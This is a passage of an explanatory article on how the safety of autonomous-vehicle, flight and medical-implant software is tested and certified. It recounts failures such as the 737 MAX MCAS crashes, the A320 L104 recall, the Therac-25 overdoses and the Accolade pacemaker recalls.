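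Learned software poses a more basic difficulty because nobody expects a perception network to be free of faults. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that the earlier conservative methods were meant for conventional safety-critical software, whereas AI systems do fail in operation. Its method therefore allows for failures and starts from a weaker prior belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit.

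That solves the mathematical problem, but somebody still has to justify the 80 per cent. Bishop and colleagues report that the 275 million miles would fall to 69 million for an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. It is hard to see how an assessor could be that confident before the cars had driven the miles. With conventional software, the confidence comes from engineers who understand why the program behaves as it does. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the method may not apply to systems containing machine learning, because their developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and cannot explain it in the same way.

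### Simulated miles

Computers can run a test much faster than real time. Ten thousand of them, each simulating 100 hours of operation per hour, would complete three billion hours in about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 look back at their earlier paper, accepts that simulation has made very long tests feasible. The limit is now how far engineers can trust the simulator and the "oracle", the part of the test system that judges whether each response was correct. If there is a one in 100 chance that the simulator omits some dangerous situation, running it for longer does not reduce that chance.

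This is a bigger problem for a car than for a pacemaker, whose simulator has to reproduce only a few electrical signals from the heart. A driving simulator needs realistic images and simulated people who behave realistically. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that when a safety monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to simulate it, and their answer depends on how they model the other road users. The paper also shows that if a log contains four errors but doesn't distinguish needless braking from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to allow for this can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

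Developers can also focus testing on rare, difficult situations, which produces failures much sooner than ordinary driving. To turn the results into a failure rate, they must know how often each situation arises on real roads. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a related shortcut for neural networks. Developers feed the network many slightly altered versions of an input, fit a bell curve to its confidence in the wrong answers, and use the curve to estimate the probability of failure. For very rare failures, the estimate comes from the far end of the curve, where there may be no samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption does not always hold.

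### Do the old miles still count?

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and its maker updates the software every six weeks. Each version then covers 12 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate, the company would have to carry over evidence from earlier versions. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program.

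*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the usual practice of counting either all the earlier evidence or none of it. Its example is a car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the paper's assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving eventually stops helping because it doesn't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

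In that example only the season changes, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad mention related methods that carry evidence over to a changed vehicle, on the assumption that the change is an improvement. A company that retrains a network therefore needs evidence that the new version is better before it can count miles driven with the old one.

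## How aircraft flight software is checked, and how it has failed

No practical test can show that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation authorities judge flight software mainly by how people wrote and checked it. They use DO-178C, a set of guidelines that committees of manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties completed in 2011. The first edition dates from 1982. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to meet its rules. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the guidelines list objectives a company has to achieve but leave the methods largely up to it.

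The FAA certifies only complete aircraft, engines and propellers, never a program by itself, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that engineers thought were separate. Rushby mentions an aircraft that retracted its slats during take-off because of false signals about its thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing. Slats are panels at the front of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed.

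### Levels, tracing and tools

The amount of checking flight software gets depends on how much harm its failure could do. Engineers assign the software a level that matches the severity class in the aircraft's hazard analysis.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Catastrophic |
| B | 69 | 18 | Hazardous |
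| C | 62 | 5 | Major |
| D | 26 | 2 | Minor |
| E | None | None | No effect on safety |

An independent check is one done by someone who didn't write the requirement or code being checked. Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives but 12 independent checks.

Much of the work is tracing. Engineers break each broad requirement into detailed ones, then link every detailed requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented or tested, and up from the code to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement and might do something nobody intended.

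Companies must also control the configuration, which means recording the exact version of every requirement, source file, test and finished program. Without those records, a company could test one version and install another. An airline can also use the records to find out quickly which of its aircraft carry a faulty version.

The programs used to build and check flight software can also contain errors. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, could insert an error. A tool that searches code for mistakes can only miss one, so the guidelines have traditionally been less strict about such tools. Showing that a compiler can be trusted, which the guidelines call qualifying it, takes so much work that most companies thoroughly test the translated program instead. DO-178C added a middle category for code-checking tools that a company uses to justify skipping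 another check.

### Four tests instead of eight

Level A demands a measure of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. It applies to decisions in the code that combine several true-or-false conditions. Take a simplified version of a rule from the early Airbus A320. After touchdown, panels called ground spoilers rise from the wings, destroying the lift so that the aircraft's weight presses its wheels onto the runway. They extend if A and (B or C), where:

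- A: the pilots have armed the spoilers
- B: the wheels are spinning fast
- C: both main landing-gear legs carry weight

A decision in the code that depends on three true-or-false conditions has eight possible combinations. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) can be met with four tests, because it only requires showing that changing each condition alone changes the outcome.

| Armed (A) | Wheels spinning (B) | Weight on both legs (C) | Spoilers extend? | What the test adds |
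|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Starting point |
| No | Yes | No | No | Only A changed from the starting point, so A matters |
| Yes | No | No | No | Only B changed from the starting point, so B matters |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only C changed from the row above, so C matters |

The bottom row would fail if a programmer had left out C, and the starting point would fail if they had typed "and" instead of "or". This method needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ, so the saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

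The four tests can still miss a mistake. If the programmer wrote "B or C, but not both", all four tests would pass, yet the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing with the wheels spinning and weight on both legs. A separate test of an ordinary landing would reveal the mistake, so engineers don't rely on coverage alone.

Testers must derive their tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Rushby points out that this gives MC/DC two uses besides thorough testing. The tests can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so MC/DC forces people to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that no requirements-based test can reach. A company that replaced MC/DC with a cleverer form of testing might lose both benefits without noticing.

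### Careful work and rare failures

The limit for a catastrophic failure is a rate, but nothing in DO-178C measures failure rates. The guidelines instead require more evidence that the code is correct. Rushby calls this a conundrum because more evidence of correctness does not obviously mean a lower failure rate.

One way to connect the two is to ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. This is the same kind of prior confidence that conservative Bayesian methods start from. Perfect software never fails, so:

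P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that shutdown software is imperfect and rely on testing to reduce the probability that it will fail. Aviation in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the development process has to make imperfection extremely unlikely. Under that assumption, if a crash-free record proved a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, fewer than one Level A program in a billion would be imperfect.

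Rushby doesn't believe that. Flight software had contributed to several incidents long before it had run for a billion hours, which suggests a failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Companies also test whole aircraft extensively before delivery, which could plausibly bring the second factor down to 10⁻³. That leaves 10⁻⁴ for the first, or one imperfect program in 10,000. The estimate is rough, and it mixes failures per hour with failures per demand, as Rushby admits, but it is far higher than one in a billion.

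There is little direct evidence on how well the guidelines work. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a paper on the previous edition, Daniels (2014) found no public data on how many defects remain at each level. Daniels cites an analysis of software for the C-130J military transport in which even the best programming language had one anomaly per 250 lines. Most anomalies are harmless, but the same analysis found no significant difference between Level A and Level B. That may be unsurprising, since only one objective separated those levels in that edition. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify existing open-source software to Level D and another would take it up through the higher levels, so that researchers could count the defects found at each level. The worry is that a company trying to save money will drop an objective that turns out to matter.

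Flight software has a very good safety record. When Daniels wrote, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no investigation had attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to a software failure. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights, and one accident of any severity per 880,000 flights or so. Most accidents have nothing to do with software, so these rates are an upper limit on how often software causes accidents. Software has also prevented accidents. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground used to account for half of all aviation deaths, and Rushby credits software-based terrain warnings with largely eliminating such crashes.

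DO-178C is not the only reason for flight software's good safety record. Rushby lists other likely reasons, including thorough accident investigations, designs that change slowly and a small number of companies with long experience. In 2011 these advantages were already weakening, as manufacturers outsourced software to companies with no tradition of safety work and supervised them less closely. Pilots have also compensated for software failures. In 2005 a unit that supplies motion and air data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth, and the aircraft pitched up and down until the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels suspects that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose.

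### Correct code, wrong requirement

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They write that in every case the software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. They find this striking because the checking methods are quite elementary, mostly code review, automated analysis and testing.

The spoiler rule is a good example. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, and one main leg touched down about nine seconds before the other. The wheels skimmed over the water and didn't spin up properly. The pilots had armed the spoilers, but neither of the other two conditions was true, so the spoilers stayed down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software would have passed a test of this combination, which is the third row of the test table, because the requirement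 there is "no", meaning that the spoilers should stay down.

Qantas flight 72 also fits the claim. The Airbus A330's computers were designed to ignore brief false readings of the airflow angle by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds after a spike in the data. Nobody had considered that a second spike might be present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers treated that spike as real and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. Australia's investigators knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. That is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure but some 36 times its limit for a catastrophic one. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, Airbus later redesigned how the computers process these readings.

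However, the claim is partly true by definition. In verification, code is wrong only if it departs from a written requirement. When the requirements don't mention a situation, whatever the software does there counts as a requirements error, even if an attentive programmer would have noticed the problem. The same definition keeps some accidents out of the record of software failures. Software kept the spoilers down on the A320 that was destroyed at Warsaw, but nobody counts the accident as a software failure because the code did as specified. Companies also don't publish their defect data, so researchers learn about flaws mainly from incident reports and miss most coding errors that haven't yet hurt anyone.

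Even so, if the dangerous mistakes are in the requirements, checking the code against those requirements more carefully will not find them.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. At steep angles to the airflow, the engine housings produced lift, which tended to make the nose rise too easily. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only if the airflow angle was steep and the aircraft was manoeuvring hard, and it could tilt the tail by about 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the aircraft needed MCAS at low speed too, so Boeing dropped the manoeuvring condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two airflow-angle sensors on any given flight, so a single faulty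 sensor could now trigger it.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore did not prevent Boeing from using only one sensor.

That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement and begin to correct it within about three seconds, either with the switches that adjust the tail or by cutting power to its motor. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested the tail movement in a simulator without simulating the failed sensor that might cause it. A failed sensor also set off a stall warning and misleading airspeed and altitude alerts, so real crews had to sort out several apparent emergencies at once. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked to leave it out of their manual,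 and the FAA had agreed.

On 29 October 2018 the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading. Its crew cut power to the tail's motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

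Boeing's own staff had done much of the approval work. The FAA has long authorised company employees to check compliance on its behalf. Rushby acknowledged in 2011 that this might look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but gave the counterargument that employees know their systems better than outsiders do and that there are more of them. With MCAS, that knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked.

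The United States kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Pilots now have to train for these failures in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems of this kind. The law also gives the FAA more authority over the company employees who act on its behalf and orders a review of the FAA's assumptions about how fast pilots react.

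In both crashes, MCAS moved the tail as specified, and Bloomfield and Rushby call the case typical but egregious. Under DO-178C, a major rating requires only Level C, but a higher level would have made little difference because even Level A checks would only have confirmed that MCAS responded correctly to its one sensor. The reforms are sensible because most of them deal with the requirement, the assumptions behind it and the people who approve them. They haven't ended software trouble on the MAX. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, the FAA was looking into a fault that can make an automated flight guidance system disengage during an aborted landing.

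### A safety upgrade that made the A320 less safe

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched down while cruising on autopilot, injuring 22 people. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA, says the movement lasted four to five seconds. It probably happened while control was passing between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers, which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The autopilot recovered from the pitch-down, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

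Investigators examined the computers at Thales, their manufacturer. According to SIDC, Airbus meanwhile tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but a bit flip, in which a high-energy particle hits a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. But SIDC notes that no burst of solar particles was under way on 30 October, which makes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so if SIDC is right, the aircraft was at risk on ordinary days as well as during solar storms.

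The computers became more vulnerable after a software update. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, limits the weakness to one type of the computer running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected. EASA also attributes the weakness to a software update. Airbus had introduced L104 as part of a programme named "Safety Beyond Standard", and FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that it was meant to protect against loss of control in flight. On a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* wrote that everyone was flabbergasted that somebody had got the design right, developed it further and got it wrong. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs evidently applies to upgrades too.

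Engineers have known for decades how to defend against bit flips. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the main defence: three channels do the same calculation and vote, so that the two working channels outvote the corrupted one. Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels worked as a developer on the Airbus A380's landing gear, where the program kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the error and restore the value from the others.

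The correction was quick because there were good records of which aircraft had which software. Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Mechanics checked each computer's part number and, if it indicated L104, loaded the old software or swapped the computer. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. By 1 December, three days after the alert, SIDC counted fewer than 100 aircraft still waiting. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft but estimates that only about 550 needed the change, at three hours' work and $255 in labour each.

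EASA had made the correction compulsory on 28 November. An aircraft with the faulty version could fly only to reach a workshop, without passengers and in no more than three flights. On 8 July 2026 EASA replaced that emergency order with a permanent directive, which took effect two weeks later. The directive keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but defines the faulty computers more precisely. It also allows airlines to install newer approved versions, whereas the emergency order allowed only L103+. Airbus can therefore bring back the extra protection once it has a version that withstands bit flips.

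Who made the mistake is less clear. Thales told Reuters that its computer met Airbus's specifications and that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025). The NTSB's investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. Daniels guessed that L104 added a function without enough protection in software and that the other channels didn't cross-check it. If nobody had written a requirement for that protection, the JetBlue incident was a failure of requirements, like Warsaw, Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX. If the requirement existed and the code didn't meet it, the incident would be a rare public example of flight software hurting people because verification failed.

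## How software in pacemakers and other implants is checked, and how it has failed

The best-known failure of medical software happened in a hospital radiation machine rather than an implant. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, which treated cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications. For most of that time, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), kept telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government records.

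### A correction typed too quickly

The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumours, it aimed an electron beam at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, which turned it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out and weakened them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing protected the patient.

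An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. One person wrote that software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis, but still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification for the figure.

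In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a coding error the program checked for corrections only at the start. Another part of the program registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested too small a dose. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The patient's prescription was 180 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later, and a second patient at the same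 hospital died after the same thing happened in April.

The hospital's physicist found the cause by practising the keystrokes with the operator until he could type them fast enough to trigger the fault. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them to type faster. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer, AECL had blamed a faulty switch, though it couldn't show that the switch had failed. It changed the design and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns a few months later, the hospital staff ruled out the machine as the cause, partly because of that claim.

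The Therac-20 contained the same coding error as the Therac-25. One at the University of Chicago blew fuses whenever a new class of students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, but its protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson (2017) concludes that the safety of software depends on the machine around it.

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements. That general pattern fits Bloomfield and Rushby's claim about aircraft. The Therac-25 is only a partial exception, since its faulty code could kill people only because AECL had decided that the machine didn't need any protection against software errors. The eventual repair included a circuit that shut off the beam independently of the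 program.

### Classes A, B and C

IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, dates from 2006 and has had one major amendment, in 2015. It works similarly to aviation's DO-178C. The manufacturer classifies the software by the harm it could do, and a higher class requires more work. To choose the class, engineers assume that the software will fail and ask what could happen, allowing for any protection outside the software.

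| Class | Worst result if the software fails | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury, or only an acceptable risk | A development plan, written requirements, testing of the whole system, control of versions, a process for handling reported problems |
| B | An injury that is not serious | All of the above, plus a software architecture, checks on each unit of code and tests of the units working together |
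| C | Death or serious injury | All of the above, plus a detailed design for each unit and stricter criteria for accepting its code |

Software that times a pacemaker's pulses would normally be in Class C. A company can lower the class by adding protective hardware, because protection outside the software counts. Under this rule, the Therac-20's software could have been in a lower class than the Therac-25's, even where the code was identical. This is sensible as long as the hardware works, which hazard analysis under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, has to establish.

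Class C is less prescriptive than aviation's Level A. It has no equivalent of MC/DC, the test coverage measure for flight software, and manufacturers choose their own verification methods.

A second edition has been in preparation for years, and reports conflict on when it will appear. The software company Critical Software says that the final draft stage began in May 2026 and that publication could follow by early 2027. But IEC (2026), the body that publishes the standard, gives 2028 as the target in the committee's April 2026 plan. In July the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, reported that the working group had dealt with nearly 1,500 comments and was about to issue a second committee draft. The institute expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. Until the new edition is published, the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment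 remains in force.

The new edition would cover health software in general, including fitness apps. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), it would replace the three classes with two levels, the upper one combining B and C. Some members of the German committee are already discussing how companies could keep the distinction between B and C within that level. The slow progress supports Leveson's warning that standards should not prescribe specific techniques, because updating them can take a decade.

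### What approval can show

The Therac-25 reached American hospitals through premarket notification, in which a company shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators need premarket approval, a stricter process in which the company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The FDA also reviews evidence on the device's software and manufacturing. Approval limits patients' right to sue. Significant changes to an approved device need further review unless the FDA has agreed to them in advance.

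Even so, many approved devices later need correcting. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports on research into 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, serious recalls had affected 68 of them, or 35 per cent. The figure was 47 per cent for devices that support or sustain life. The recalls came a median of 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months.

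A trial of that length would miss many faults. If 1,000 patients each use a device for nine months, the trial covers 750 device-years, and a fault that disables one device in 1,000 each year has a 47 per cent chance of not appearing. The researchers found few features of a device or its trial associated with later recalls, so regulators can't easily pick out the risky devices in advance.

The 35 per cent is the share of models recalled, not the share of individual implants that failed. It includes recalls for every kind of fault, whether they removed a model from the market or only issued new instructions.

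### Five timers and a random heart

A pacemaker's logic is simple enough for researchers to check it more thoroughly than any trial can. The most common type has one lead in an upper chamber of the heart (the atrium) and one in a lower chamber (the ventricle). *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, by Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, represents this logic as five timers with typical clinical settings, based on descriptions from the manufacturer Boston Scientific.

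| Timer | Setting | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 1,000 ms | If no atrial beat has come 850 ms after the last ventricular beat, pace the atrium |
| Atrium to ventricle | 150 ms | If no ventricular beat follows an atrial beat within 150 ms, pace the ventricle |
| Upper rate | 400 ms | Never pace the ventricle within 400 ms of its last beat; hold the pulse until then |
| Atrial pause | 100 ms | After a ventricular beat, do not respond to atrial signals for 100 ms |
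| Ventricular pause | 150 ms | After a ventricular beat, do not respond to ventricular signals for 150 ms |

If the heart produces no beats of its own, the device paces the atrium after 850 milliseconds and the ventricle 150 milliseconds later, which makes 60 beats a minute. The upper rate timer limits pacing to 150 beats a minute. The two pauses in sensing keep the device from mistaking electrical noise, or the echo of a beat, for a new beat.

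The researchers connected the timers to a model of a heart that could beat at any moment or not at all. They then ran a model checker, a program that works through every situation a model can reach. A beat can come at infinitely many moments, but the checker groups together those that have the same effect on the timers, which leaves a finite number of cases. It proved that, with these settings and for any heart, the ventricle never goes more than 1,000 milliseconds without a beat and the device never paces it within 400 milliseconds of the last one.

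But a pacemaker can keep to both limits and still harm a patient. In some people the atria occasionally race. The tissue between the chambers normally blocks most of the extra beats, so the ventricles keep a reasonable rate. A pacemaker bypasses this tissue because its second timer makes it pace the ventricle after each atrial beat it detects. The researchers modelled a heart whose ventricles would beat 75 to 120 times a minute unaided, and found that the device could hold them at 150 indefinitely. The checker had not reported this earlier because 150 is within the permitted range. The researchers knew about the problem from medical practice and had to check for it specifically.

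Real pacemakers handle a racing atrium with an extra function called mode switching. The device counts atrial beats that come less than 350 milliseconds apart. If it counts enough of them and the racing continues for several more beats, it stops following the atrium and paces the ventricle at a steady rate. When the researchers added this function to the model and repeated the proof, the lower limit no longer held. As the device switched back to normal, it began timing the next pulse from the latest atrial beat instead of the last ventricular beat. If that atrial beat came just before the 1,000 milliseconds ran out, the ventricle waited another 150. A single gap of 1.15 seconds would probably do no harm, but testers could easily miss a fault that appears only if a beat arrives in one 150-millisecond window.

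A proof of this kind applies to a model, so the company still has to show that the code in the device matches the model. Jiang and colleagues checked only one set of timer values, although doctors adjust them for each patient. The pacemaker work that Kwiatkowska describes went further and searched for the delays that make the best use of the battery. IEC 62304 doesn't require such proofs, even for Class C.

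### Why the failure counts disagree

Software's share of medical device failures ranges from under one per cent to about a third, depending on what researchers count. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) examined 5,294 American recalls of all kinds of medical devices. *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* (Zhang, Kriza and colleagues, 2015) covers 103 recalls of heart implants, including stents as well as electronic devices. *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) analyses 121 notices from 20 countries. *Reliability and longevity of implantable defibrillators* (Hauser, Casey and colleagues, 2021) counts malfunctions in individual devices, using the manufacturers' published performance reports.

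| Study | What it counted | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | All US device recalls, 2006–2011 | 14.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Heart implant recalls, 2004–2014 | 15.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The 15 pacemaker recalls among them | 33.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | Problems behind 50 follow-up notices, 2014–2024 | 31% |
| Hauser and colleagues | Defibrillator malfunctions that compromised therapy, 2010–2019 | 0.7% |

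The last row covers ten of the 1,537 malfunctions in a population of about 1.15 million defibrillators. Batteries caused 890 and electronics 425. If each defibrillator had worked for one year, together they would have run for about ten billion hours. Ten failures would then be a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, equal to aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition. Many of the devices had worked for longer, which would make the rate lower.

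That is an impressive result, but the count leaves out most of the ways software can go wrong. The data included a malfunction only if someone removed the device and returned it, and the manufacturer then found that it had worked outside its specification. Doctors can often correct a software fault with an update, so the device stays in the patient and the fault is never counted. A device that follows a bad specification hasn't malfunctioned by this definition, so the pacemaker that drives a healthy ventricle at 150 beats a minute wouldn't be counted either. The record of flight software has the same gap.

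Recall counts, by contrast, can overstate the harm software does. Every copy of a program contains the same fault, so a company may recall a whole product line over a mistake that has hurt nobody. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) studied 15 years of software recalls in which no one died or was injured. Each recall also counts once, whether it covers ten devices or a million. In the data from Alemzadeh and colleagues, software accounted for 64 per cent of the recalls caused by computer-related faults but only 19 per cent of the devices recalled. The average software recall involved about 3,000 devices and the average hardware recall nearly 24,000.

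Of the 121 notices in the European study, 50 were updates to earlier ones and were initially coded "no apparent event". Software came level with electrical faults, at 31 per cent each, only after Ren and colleagues traced the updates to the original problems. Those percentages apply only to the updates. Companies may also publish more updates about software, since each new version gives them something to announce.

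The studies are therefore compatible. Software faults are a common reason for correcting implants, but they are rarely recorded as the reason a defibrillator stopped treating its patient. The true number of injuries is uncertain because reporting is poor. Leveson and Turner cite a 1980s US government study that found the FDA heard about fewer than one per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that devices caused in hospitals. The law has since become stricter, but good data helps only if someone examines it. Hauser and colleagues argue that figures published in 2014 and 2015 could have revealed a dangerous battery defect in Abbott's defibrillators. Doctors received a warning in October 2016, after two deaths.

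### A protective mode that became a hazard

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers show how hard it can be to tell whether a failure comes from the battery or the software. The devices have a Safety Mode for critical faults. If the electronics restart three times within 48 hours, the pacemaker permanently switches from its normal programming to a few fixed settings. This design is reasonable because basic pacing is better than none.

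In some Accolade pacemakers, the battery developed a high internal resistance. Its voltage could then dip when the device drew extra power, such as for radio communication, and the dip could restart the electronics. Devices whose batteries still had useful life left went into Safety Mode while patients were going about their day. Safety Mode uses fixed settings that doctors cannot adjust, and one of these settings makes the device more likely to mistake electrical signals from the chest muscles for heartbeats. The pacemaker may then withhold a pulse that the patient needs. The only way out of Safety Mode is an operation to replace the device.

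The FDA warned about the problem in December 2024. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* links it to more than 800 injuries and two deaths. In September 2025 Boston Scientific released an update meant to detect a failing battery early and keep the device out of Safety Mode. With the update, however, some radio functions did not switch off when they should have, and a new daily battery test could give wrong readings near a magnet. The company said neither fault affected pacing and urged doctors to keep installing the update, since the alternative for many patients was surgery.

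A second update, released in March 2026, corrects both faults. The associated recall covers more than 1.4 million devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again*. The recall is Class I, the FDA's most serious category, but no one has to send a device back.

Software contributed to the Accolade failures, although a table of causes would probably list them under batteries. The rule that three restarts mean a critical fault was a software requirement, and the people who wrote it evidently did not expect a weak battery to trigger it so often in patients going about their daily lives. Software was also the remedy for devices that surgeons would otherwise have had to replace.

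Updating an implant carries some risk because the patient is depending on it at the time. In August 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 American pacemakers from St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought that year. Researchers had shown that someone nearby with the right radio equipment could change a device's settings or drain its battery, though nobody knew of an attack on a patient. Installing the update took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Abbott estimated from earlier updates that 0.003 per cent of devices would stop working completely, or about 14 if every eligible patient accepted. Doctors had to weigh this small, known risk against that of an attack, whose probability nobody could estimate, and the FDA advised them to discuss the decision with each patient.

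### Implants that adjust themselves

Some newer devices change their own treatment from minute to minute. Most of them do this by following rules that people wrote, so they are less like driverless cars than they may sound.

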